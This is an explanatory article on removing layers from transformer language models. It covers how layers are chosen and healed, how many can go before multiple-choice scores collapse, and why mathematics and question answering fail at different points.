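# Removing layers from transformer language models, and which abilities fail first

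## What happens when a layer is taken out of a transformer?

Layer removal means deleting or skipping whole layers of a trained neural network and then testing what the network can still do. Engineers also call it layer pruning or depth pruning, and use it to make language models smaller and faster. Researchers use it as a lesion study, reasoning that if a model loses an ability along with a layer, the layer had something to do with that ability. Many language models keep most of their score on multiple-choice knowledge questions until they have lost a fifth to a half of their layers, then drop abruptly to the level of guessing. Their ability to do multi-step mathematics, however, can break down after the loss of one or two layers. Understanding this difference requires knowing what a layer does, how experimenters remove one, and how they score the remaining model.

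### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Meta's Llama-2-7B, which many of these experiments use, has seven billion parameters and 32 layers. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers.

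A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers read from it and write to it. If x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f is whatever that layer's attention and feed-forward parts compute (with different weights in every layer), then

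x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Apply this from the bottom of the stack to the top and the final vector is a sum, the original token vector plus one contribution from each layer:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum. The vector that would have entered the deleted layer goes straight into the next one, which can accept it because the layers' input and output vectors are all the same size.

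Networks without this bypass fail when a layer is removed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from two kinds of image classifier. A 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. A 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, hardly changed, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. They explain the difference by the number of routes from input to output. Data can go through or around each residual block, which makes 2^54 routes, and deleting a block closes half of them. VGG has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it. When ten blocks were deleted from the residual network, only one route in 1,024 was still open, yet the error rate stayed around 0.2.

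Counting routes makes the network sound safer than it is, because the terms of the sum depend on one another. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, put this mismatch at the centre of their account. Suppose an experimenter deletes layer 10. In the intact model, the vector leaving layer 11 is

x(10) + f₁₀(x(10)) + f₁₁(x(10) + f₁₀(x(10)))

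and after the deletion it is

x(10) + f₁₁(x(10))

When layer 10 is removed, layer 11 receives a vector that lacks layer 10's contribution and computes its own contribution from it. Layer 12 then receives a vector that lacks layer 10's contribution and includes an altered one from layer 11, and the errors carry on through the later layers. None of these layers was trained on such inputs. They may hardly be affected if layer 10 made only a small change to the vector, but if the change was large, the error can grow from layer to layer.

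This double effect makes layer-removal results harder to interpret. If a model can no longer add after losing layer 10, that layer may have done the addition, or it may have kept the residual stream in a form that the later layers doing the addition could use. Removing the layer is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Removing the first layer usually does far more damage than removing any one of the middle layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without the first layer, the predictions spread almost at random over the vocabulary, but deleting most middle layers changed the predicted next token little. They infer that the first layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the later layers receive the wrong kind of input. Similarly, in an experiment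 in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting any layer except the very first barely raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Both experiments scored next-token prediction on ordinary text, where most tokens are easy to predict, so a layer that matters only for long division would look harmless.

Some experimenters remove the layer from the program that runs the model. Others leave it in place and set all its weights to zero, as Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues did in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025). Both methods have the same effect in the Llama and Qwen models tested in that paper, because a layer with zero weights adds nothing to the stream. The paper describes a zeroed layer's output as a normalised copy of its input, but these models apply normalisation (rescaling the vector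 to a standard size) on the side branch, before the attention and feed-forward parts, and not to the stream itself. A zeroed layer would still change the stream only in designs that normalise the stream after each addition, as the original transformer did.

### From BERT to ShortGPT

Researchers first removed layers from transformers to save computing power. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) dropped each layer with probability 0.2 during training, a method they called LayerDrop, so that every other layer could later be removed without retraining. Transformers trained in the ordinary way did poorly when cut like this. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) did without this special training. They removed layers from the 12-layer models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet,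 then fine-tuned the remaining layers on each language-understanding task. Removing the top layers worked best, with models up to 40% smaller keeping up to 98% of their performance. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed about a quarter of the layers from four larger, text-generating models without retraining, and the models kept between 85% and 92% of their average benchmark scores.

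Fan and colleagues got poor results when they removed layers from ordinary transformers, while *ShortGPT* reported good ones, but the findings conflict less than they seem to because the experiments differed. Fan and colleagues removed alternate layers from shallow networks (16 layers for language modelling, six in the translation decoder), which creates a new mismatch at every gap, and tested the networks on predicting or writing text. *ShortGPT* removed layers from much deeper models and used mostly multiple-choice tests.

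### Three designs

Experimenters remove layers in three main ways, and the designs answer different questions.

Gromov and colleagues remove a contiguous block of layers. They choose how many layers to remove, find the block of that length whose removal should disturb the stream least, cut it out and join the ends. This leaves only one mismatched join. Repeating the process with longer blocks gives a curve of score against the fraction of layers removed, which shows how many layers the model can lose and still do a task. The curve is a poor guide to which layer mattered, because the search is redone for each length, and the best block of eleven layers to remove need not contain the best block of ten.

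Men and colleagues run the intact model on a sample of text from PG19, a collection of books, and score each layer by how much it changes the stream. They then delete layers one after another, starting with the lowest score. Each cut includes all the layers removed in the previous one, so if performance falls suddenly between two points on the curve, the layer deleted last is a possible cause. But that layer may be no more important than the others, and the model may just have lost too many layers by then. The ranking also becomes outdated, since it comes from the intact model and every deletion changes what the later layers receive.

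In practice, these two designs often produce the same cut. Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama-2-7B, in the order 27, 26, 25, 28, 24, 29, 23, 21 and 22. Together, these layers form an unbroken run from 21 to 29. The layers they removed from each of the other three models in their main comparison also form a single run.

In single-layer removal, used by Nepal and colleagues and by Lad and colleagues, researchers remove one layer, run the whole test, put the layer back and repeat with the next. The result is a damage profile, the accuracy lost at each position in the stack. Researchers can use it to find a critical layer, one whose removal alone destroys most of a model's accuracy on some task, and to test whether two tasks depend on the same layers. The method is slow, taking Nepal and colleagues 4 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each model and test. It can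 also miss layers that matter. If two layers can stand in for each other, removing either one does no harm and both look useless, although the model needs at least one of them. A flat damage profile is therefore weak evidence that a task needs few layers.

### Choosing layers by similarity

Trying every combination of layers would take far too long, so the first two designs need a quick way to estimate which layers can be removed with the least damage. Both look at how much the stream changes direction on its way through, based on the cosine of the angle between the vector going in and the vector coming out. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

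Gromov and colleagues convert the cosine into an angular distance,

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine)

which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. They measure it across the whole candidate block, from the vector entering the first layer of the block to the vector entering the first layer after it, and average over many texts. Men and colleagues score single layers with Block Influence,

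BI = 1 − cosine

averaged over texts and over all the tokens in them. The formula is still in use, and reappears unchanged in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

If a layer's input and output have a cosine of 0.98, the angle between them is about 0.200 radians, or 11.5 degrees. Dividing by π gives an angular distance of about 0.064, while the Block Influence is 0.02. At a cosine of 0.90, the angular distance is about 0.144 and the Block Influence is 0.10. When each layer is measured on a single pair of vectors, both measures always rank the layers in the same order by how much they rotated the stream, since both fall as the cosine rises. Their averages can rank layers differently, partly because Gromov and colleagues use only the last token of each text.

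A layer can matter even if it barely changes the stream's direction. Deep layers score low partly because the stream they add to is longer. Men and colleagues show that in a network with random weights and the usual modern placement of normalisation, the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of depth, while each layer's contribution stays about the same size. Suppose every contribution had length 1 and was at right angles to the stream so far. The cosine between the stream's old and new directions would be 0.89 at the fifth layer and 0.98 at the twenty-sixth, even though the two contributions are the same length. This result is for random weights, but Men and colleagues also saw high similarity in the deep layers of trained models.

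The effect of removing a layer also depends on how later layers use its contribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can store different information in different subspaces of the stream, and that a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions out of what may be thousands. A layer could therefore write something small in a direction that a later layer depends on heavily, and neither measure would reflect that dependence. Block Influence does predict harm on average text well. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores generally raised perplexity more, but this doesn't establish whether the score also predicts harm to arithmetic.

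The ranking also depends on what the experimenter wants to preserve. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen models changes substantially with the objective used for calibration. If this holds generally, a layer is redundant only for a particular purpose.

### Cutting from the end, and healing

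A simpler method is to choose layers by position, without measuring anything. Deep layers usually resemble their neighbours most, so one can start near the top of the stack and work backwards. Gromov and colleagues did this but always kept the very last layer, while the version that Men and colleagues call reverse-order removes the last layer first. Both methods can be reported as "removing the deepest layers", but their effects on the model can be quite different. When Men and colleagues removed only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing just its attention part gave 7.65, and removing just its feed-forward part gave 12.35. They take this to mean that the final feed-forward part is, in effect, part of the step that turns vectors into next-token probabilities.

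Healing is a short round of further training after layers are removed, meant to let the remaining layers adjust to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. They froze the original weights and trained only small matrices added to the feed-forward parts, a method called QLoRA. Llama 2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as many. They argue that so little training can only repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, and cannot teach the model new facts. Their main evidence is that removing layers backwards from the end works badly without healing, but with healing it works about as well as carefully searching for the best block to remove, up to half the layers of Llama-2-70B.

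Papers differ in how they retrain a cut model. In one experiment, Men and colleagues replaced the missing layers with small new modules and trained on 50 billion tokens, about 300 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used for the same model. With that much training, a model could plausibly learn new ways of doing a task. Tests on an unhealed model measure what the remaining layers do as they are, whereas healing lets those layers adjust first. Studies that remove a single layer usually skip healing, so their results don't separate the two kinds of damage described earlier.

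### The tests and how they are marked

The last choice is the test, and how it is marked matters as much as its subject. In likelihood scoring, a program computes the probability the model gives each listed option and takes the most probable as the model's answer. In generation scoring, the model writes its answer, often after a chain of thought (the intermediate steps of the solution), and a program or a second language model marks the text. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, used a second model to mark their mathematics tests so that correct answers would not be marked wrong for odd formatting. They also report pass@k, the estimated share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

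| Benchmark | What it asks | Usual marking | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects, up to professional level | Likelihood | 25% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a short passage | Likelihood | 50% |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible of four endings to an everyday scene | Likelihood | 25% |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions with no options given | Generation; looks for the right answer in the reply | About 0 |
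| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | Generation; final number | About 0 |
| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | Generation; final answer | About 0 |
| AIME | 15 problems per paper from a hard US contest, answers from 0 to 999 | Generation; final number | About 0.1% |
| HumanEval+ | 164 short Python functions to write | Generation; the code must pass every test | About 0 |
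| XSum | A one-sentence summary of a news article | Generation; word overlap with a human summary | No fixed level |

The score a model falls to when it collapses differs between benchmarks. A collapsed model still gets about a quarter of MMLU right, because likelihood scoring always selects one of the four options. The same model scores zero on GSM8K, where even a solution that reasons correctly for ten lines and then slips gets no credit. The rules for scoring generated answers also vary in strictness. Nepal and colleagues accepted a TriviaQA reply if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, but required the correct final result on mathematics problems.

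The scoring method can greatly change a model's benchmark result even with no layers removed. When Gromov and colleagues tested the intact Llama-2-70B on MMLU, it scored about 69% under likelihood scoring and about 43% when it had to write out a chain of thought first.

Scores on two of the tests, AIME24 and BoolQ, are easy to misread. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little unless the experimenter averages over repeated runs. On BoolQ, roughly 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model can score that much by always answering "yes", and the nominal chance level of 50% is too low a baseline. When Men and colleagues cut 20%, 25% and 31% of Mamba-2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer, it scored 62.2% on BoolQ each time, slightly above the intact model's 60.7%. The damaged model had most likely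 started answering "yes" to nearly every question.

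## How many layers can go before question answering fails?

Gromov and colleagues measured this on seven open-weight models: Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), first-generation Qwen (7 and 14 billion), Mistral-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). For every block length, they removed the run of layers with the smallest average angular distance over 10,000 web texts, then healed the model and tested it on MMLU and BoolQ.

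MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as the removed block of layers grew, then dropped steeply to 25%, the score from guessing. Model families differed in how many layers they could lose before the drop.

| Model family | Layers when intact | Collapse threshold on MMLU | Layers gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | About 35% | 11 |
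| Phi-2 | 32 | About 25% | 8 |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | 32, 40 | About 20% | 6, 8 |

BoolQ scores followed the same pattern, with thresholds in the same 20–55% range, but healing mattered more than it did on MMLU. On MMLU, the unhealed models already had the flat stretch and the sudden drop, and healing only raised the scores a little and meant that slightly more layers could be removed before the drop.

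The result held when Gromov and colleagues varied the prompt and the random seed used in healing. But when they removed random layers or the shallowest ones from Llama-2-7B, MMLU accuracy fell clearly sooner. The thresholds apply to the best set of layers this method could find to remove, so a model with a 45% threshold may fail sooner if other layers are removed.

The low figure for Qwen may be partly due to the method. In most of the models, the deep layers resembled each other most, but the Qwen models also had patches of high similarity among their shallow layers. Gromov and colleagues think this explains the short flat stretch. If so, angular distance may have selected the wrong layers, and removing others might have harmed Qwen's performance less.

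### Dropping the deepest layers

Gromov and colleagues' simpler rule removes layers backwards from the second-to-last layer. Removing 30 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers this way takes out layers 50 to 79, so layer 80 receives its input directly from layer 49.

Without healing, Llama-2-70B's scores on both tests fell quickly towards the level of random guessing. With healing, the careful search kept only slightly more accuracy than the simple rule before the drop, and the simple rule may have delayed the drop a little.

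The simple rule probably depends so much on healing because of where it joins the remaining layers. In nearly all the models, the final layer changes the residual stream far more than its neighbours do, and under the simple rule its input comes from much earlier in the stack. The careful search often leaves a few ordinary layers between the join and the final layer.

Better healing might raise the thresholds further. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) reports that retraining the output layer and the last few layers after layer removal restored more accuracy than LoRA, the family of methods Gromov and colleagues used.

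### Llama-3, Qwen3 and later models

All seven of these models date from 2023. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, ran a newer comparison on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and the older Llama-2-7B. They removed one layer at a time, recalculated Block Influence after each removal, and started again from a fresh cut if accuracy dropped too fast. They measured the collapse without healing the models first.

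On ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, both Llama models' accuracy held up with 4 of their 32 layers removed but had collapsed by 12. Qwen3-4B's accuracy held up with 4 of its 36 layers removed but had collapsed by 11. Llama-2-7B therefore failed with at most 37.5% of its layers removed, well below the 45% or more that Gromov and colleagues found on MMLU. The gap must come from the experiments, which used different tests and treated healing differently. In the one experiment that includes both generations, Llama-3 is not obviously less tolerant of layer removal than Llama-2, although the range between 4 and 12 layers is wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

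Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed MMLU results for newer models in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. Instead of healing, they used a linear repair, fitting one matrix for each gap so that the output of the layer before it approximates what the missing layers would have produced. The fitting used only about 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

They also compared layer cuts chosen by Block Influence with cuts chosen by a step-by-step search that tests each candidate model after repair, and the table shows both. They searched either for the model that best predicted Wikipedia text or for the one that most often gave the right letter on 285 MMLU questions kept separate from the test.

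| Model | Layers removed | Intact MMLU score | Block Influence | Search on Wikipedia text | Search on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 63.5% | 36.1% | 25.1% | 31.3% |
| | 10 of 28 | | 23.8% | 24.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 60.6% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 53.0% |
| | 13 of 34 | | 23.8% | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 68.4% | 67.1% | 27.0% | 67.6% |
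| | 12 of 32 | | 58.4% | 24.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 80.8% | 68.4% | 24.7% | 75.1% |
| | 15 of 40 | | 24.6% | 24.0% | 53.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B behaves much like the older Llamas. It loses about one point with a quarter of its layers removed and still scores far above chance with three eighths removed. Qwen3-14B tolerates losing a smaller share of its layers, but more than the 20% reported for the first Qwen models.

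The differences between columns are as large as those between models. Gemma-3-4B has collapsed after losing the eight layers picked by Block Influence, but it scores 53% after losing a different eight. A collapse threshold for "Gemma" or "Qwen" therefore means little without the method used to choose the layers. The search algorithm seems to matter less than the calibration set-up that guides it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that, with that set-up fixed, elaborate searches chose much the same layers as simple ones.

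How many layers can go also depends on the test. Removing the twelve layers chosen using Block Influence left Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score at 58.4% but cut its score on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC, from 79.7% to 38.2%. This fits with the collapse that Shi and colleagues saw on ARC with the same fraction of layers removed.

There is less evidence for larger recent models. Su and colleagues removed 16 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, and the best cut they tried lowered its MMLU score from 83.5% to 57.6%. They did not run the MMLU-directed search on this model, so a better cut may well exist. *E³-Pruner* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B had an average benchmark score of 75.8% with an eighth of its layers removed and 72.8% with a quarter removed. When another method, Sheared-LLaMA, was used to remove a quarter of the layers, the model scored 57.3%.

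### Do heavily trained models tolerate less?

Gromov and colleagues noticed that larger, deeper models generally tolerated bigger cuts, and offered two explanations. Small models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer spare parameters, or deep models may have more layers to lose.

Larger models seem to tolerate pruning better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at 50% pruning, Qwen3-32B's average score fell from 72.1% to 66.5%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 65.4% to 47.6%. The method removes smaller structures inside the model, not whole layers, so the result supports only the general trend.

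The evidence that heavy training makes models less tolerant of pruning is weaker. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, two small models with high scores for their size, lost accuracy much faster than LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B. Llama-3.2-3B dropped sharply before 20% pruning, while the two larger models stayed competitive up to 30–40%. Sengupta and colleagues think that efficient models have less capacity to spare. But the difference could also come from size, since the larger models have several times as many parameters, and the accuracy averages combine layer removal with other kinds of pruning.

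The Llama models allow a cleaner comparison because Meta trained all three Llama-2 sizes on the same 2 trillion tokens. The 7B model was therefore trained on ten times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B, yet the MMLU scores of all three collapsed after roughly the same fraction of layers was removed. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and still keeps nearly all of its MMLU score with eight layers removed. If heavier training makes MMLU scores more sensitive to layer removal, the effect is small in this family.

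Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tested five models at different points in training by skipping one layer at a time and counting how often the most probable next token changed. They used up to three kinds of text per model, for 11 combinations of model and text. Skipping a layer changed more predictions late in training than early on in eight of them, though the increase could be modest, as in OLMo-2 1B, where the rate rose from 24.3% to 26.7%. The other three combinations all came from OLMo-2 7B, where the rate on general text fell from 14.6% to 13.1%.

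This suggests that models often, but not always, depend more on each layer as training goes on. However, Tao and colleagues measured next-token choices after removing one layer, and none of these studies tracked how the MMLU collapse threshold changes during training. Gromov and colleagues listed that experiment among their open questions.

### Is the knowledge in the layers that remain?

Gromov and colleagues wanted to find out where a model stores knowledge. They reason that if a model can lose a layer and still answer the questions, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge those questions need. They think the flat stretch in accuracy could mean that current training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge. Because mathematics suffered from the first cuts in the same experiments, they favour the view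 that knowledge is stored mainly in the shallower layers and that the deeper ones handle more complex computation.

They leave open whether knowledge sits in the shallow layers, the middle layers or throughout the stack. In the earlier research they cite, some studies place facts in the middle layers, others place them in the final ones, and attempts to edit individual facts suggest that models spread them across many layers.

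The argument shows only that the removed layers are unnecessary. They could still hold knowledge, because the remaining layers might hold copies of the same facts. Healing raises a different problem, since the training might restore something the cut removed.

Healing is the easier explanation to rule out, at least for MMLU, because the unhealed models in the main experiment already kept most of their scores. For Llama-2-7B, the best healing setting was also the most restrictive, with matrices of rank 2. A full-size model then has about 2.9 million adjustable numbers, or 0.04% of its weights, which seems far too few to relearn exam material in 57 subjects from ordinary web pages. Gromov and colleagues chose this setting by its MMLU score, which makes the healed curve look slightly better than it should but doesn't affect the unhealed curve.

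Some layers are partly redundant with each other. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already treated the harmlessness of single deletions as a sign that neighbouring layers hold similar representations. Shi and colleagues provide a direct example on MMLU, where Llama-3-8B scored 57.0% without layer 17, 61.4% without layer 18 and 41.4% without both. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses unless the intact model scores above 77%, which is well beyond Llama-3-8B, so each layer apparently compensated for part of the other's absence.

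Su and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia text in four model families. In all four, removing two nearby pairs of layers raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each pair alone, except for a few critical layers, mostly at the start of the stack. This excess shrank as the pairs got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It remained when they replaced each removed pair with its average output, so unusual inputs to later layers were not the only cause.

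This short range limits what redundancy can explain. Removing a block of 30 neighbouring layers removes both members of most such pairs. Duplicates could preserve the block's knowledge only if they were many layers away, and Su and colleagues' measurements show little sign of that. Those measurements used loss on Wikipedia text rather than MMLU accuracy, though, so distant copies of particular facts remain possible.

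The best support for Gromov and colleagues' view comes from the failed cuts in the table above. Su and colleagues chose which layers to remove by their effect on Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, this method removed middle layers, and MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. With a quarter of their layers gone, the models still put 80–93% of their probability on the four answer letters and did not just repeat one letter. They still followed the test's format but could no longer pick the right answer, even though many deep layers remained. If those deep layers held a complete second copy of the knowledge, it was unusable without the middle layers.

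That makes the middle layers necessary for MMLU, but it doesn't show that they store the facts. They might retrieve facts from earlier layers or match an answer to its letter. A collapsed score also doesn't show what the model has lost. Llama-2-70B, cut by the deepest-first rule, scored close to guessing before healing and close to normal afterwards, so most of what it needed must have survived the cut. Shi and colleagues found that models missing half their layers still produced internal vectors resembling those of the intact model's deep layers, even though their accuracy had collapsed.

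MMLU also tests only some of what a model knows. The eight-layer cut that left Llama-3.1-8B with 67.1% on MMLU raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.7 to 39.4, even after repair. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) removed layers without repair from eight models, including three from the Qwen3.5 series. Removing more than two layers raised every model's perplexity on educational web text by over 10%. They, too, warn against treating similar layers as unused. The deeper layers help to predict ordinary text, possibly in part through knowledge of names, dates and details that MMLU doesn't test.

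## Why does question answering fail suddenly?

Gromov and colleagues found that healed models got gradually worse at predicting ordinary web text as they lost more layers, with no jump where MMLU scores fell to chance. They measured prediction by loss, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a higher loss means worse prediction. In healed Llama-2-70B, the loss rose gently until at least 80% of the layers were gone, but MMLU accuracy collapsed when around half were gone.

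Without healing, the loss also rose fairly sharply to the level of blind guessing, at about the same fraction of layers removed where the test scores collapsed. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the sudden drop in accuracy.

### How steady damage can produce a sudden failure

Part of the answer is that accuracy records which option comes first, but not by how much. Suppose the right option leads its closest rival by 2.0 in score, and each removed layer costs it 0.15. (The scores are logits, the raw numbers a model converts into probabilities.) With only two options, the results are:

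| Layers removed | Lead of the right option | Its probability | Loss on this answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88.1% | 0.13 | Right |
| 12 | 0.20 | 55.0% | 0.60 | Right |
| 13 | 0.05 | 51.2% | 0.67 | Right |
| 14 | −0.10 | 47.5% | 0.74 | Wrong |

The loss gets worse with every removal, and the fourteenth does hardly more damage than the thirteenth. But the mark changes only once.

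This works for one question, but MMLU has thousands, and their leads differ. With the same reduction per layer, a question with a lead of 0.5 fails at the fourth removal and one with a lead of 4.0 at the twenty-seventh. If the leads were spread evenly between 0 and 4, accuracy would fall in nearly a straight line from the start. For most questions to fail together, they must either have almost the same lead or share a cause of failure.

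### Answers change before the score does

The leads vary, and answers change well before accuracy collapses. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B and counted how many MMLU answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The count rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, even while accuracy hardly changed.

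Accuracy stayed flat because switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. When the chat version of this model was right, its top answer was on average 72 percentage points more probable than the next. When it was wrong, the gap was only 44 points, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Dutta and colleagues show this with models whose weights they had rounded to save memory. One 4-bit method changed 6.1% of the 13B chat model's right answers and 14.4% of its wrong ones.

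If a model had answered half of 1,000 test questions correctly, those rates would turn about 31 right answers wrong and change 72 wrong ones. If a third of the 72 became correct, the model would gain 24 right answers. Its score would drop by less than one percentage point, even though over a hundred answers would change.

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a similar balance across 19 models and nine kinds of damage, including layer removal. When the most probable token only narrowly led the runner-up, the damage shrank that lead about as often as it widened it. The fixed reduction of 0.15 per layer is therefore too simple, because removing a layer can help the right option on one question and hurt it on another.

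Shifts in both directions can explain why accuracy stays flat at first, but not why it then drops suddenly. As the damage grows, it should also start to change answers that led by a wide margin, so accuracy should decline gradually. A fall to chance within a few layers still suggests that most questions depend on something in common.

### Reading an answer from the middle of the model

Shi and colleagues looked for this common cause in the layer where the right answer first ranks above the alternatives. They used the logit lens, which reads a prediction off an intermediate layer by putting that layer's vector through the model's output step and skipping the layers in between. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the answer the model would give if it had to produce one at that layer.

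Shi and colleagues applied the lens to every layer and compared the scores of the listed options. Their decision margin for layer l is

DM(l) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [z(i, right) − max z(i, wrong)]

where N is the number of questions and z(i, ·) is an option's logit on question i, read at layer l. The second term is the score of the strongest wrong option. If the right option scores 4.0 and the best wrong one 2.0, that question contributes +2.0. If they score 2.4 and 3.1, it contributes −0.7. The average of the two is +0.65, a positive margin even though the model gets one of the two questions wrong.

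A model can do somewhat better than chance even when its average margin is negative. If all four scores were random, the right option would come first a quarter of the time, but on average it would score below the best of the other three.

In the intact models, the margin was negative through the early and middle layers, then abruptly turned positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

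During much of the silent phase, one option dominated the predictions whatever the question was. In Llama-3-8B, this lasted until about layer 13. The predictions spread over the other options between layers 13 and 18, and after that the model chose each option about as often as that option was correct.

### What happens when the cuts reach the silent phase

Shi and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence first, mostly late ones. When they removed layers only from the decisive phase, the margin shrank but was still positive at the output. Once they had also removed enough layers from the silent phase, the margin stayed negative through to the output.

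The layers removed from the two Llama models fit this account well. The eleven-layer cut to Llama-3-8B removed layers 18 to 28, and the twelve-layer cut also removed layer 17. In Llama-2-7B, the first eleven layers removed were 19 to 29, and the twelfth was layer 14. Both models had collapsed on ARC by the twelfth removal, just as the cuts passed the transition.

If all the questions depend on the same stage of processing, that would explain why they fail together. Without that stage, the model would get questions wrong even where the right answer had a wide lead over the others.

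Shi and colleagues don't identify what the stage does, but it may connect the model's answer to a letter, which multiple-choice questions require whatever their subject. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats answering as two steps, choosing the content of an answer and then binding it to a symbol. Earlier work cited there found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and make the model more likely to output it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) used an artificial task to separate knowing an answer from being able to give it in this format. If only a few layers do the binding, questions about history and physics would both need them.

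### The transition in other experiments

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found a similar jump in four models, using 100 questions from each of four tests. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most in the ranking of options.

| Model | Layer of the jump | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 23 on SuperGPQA |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | None |
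| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | None |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 33 on SuperGPQA |

In most cases, accuracy was close to chance until a particular layer, where it jumped. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, averaged 26% over the layers before the jump and 87% from the jump onwards. On another test, using three or five answer options instead of four did not change the layer where accuracy jumped in either Qwen or Llama.

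The Llama result agrees with that of Shi and colleagues, but the Qwen result puts the transition five layers earlier. The Qwen results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different versions of Qwen3-4B and different definitions of the transition. But Qwen has eleven layers from the transition onwards by one definition and six by the other, a large difference if that number is meant to predict how many layers can be removed.

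The MMLU thresholds in Gromov and colleagues' experiments provide a rough independent check on these transitions, though the model versions and tests differ. Mistral-7B has twelve layers from its jump onwards, and its MMLU score collapsed after about eleven layers were removed, which is a close match. The match is looser for Llama-2-7B, which has thirteen layers from its jump onwards but whose score, after healing, collapsed only after 14 to 18 layers were removed.

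The logit lens is a weak point in both studies. It depends on middle layers storing information in the format the output step uses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that their format may be very different. The right answer could already be present in a form the lens can't read. It could also be at another position in the text, such as the option's own words, and not yet have reached the end of the prompt. In either case, the lens would miss an answer that the "silent" layers already contain.

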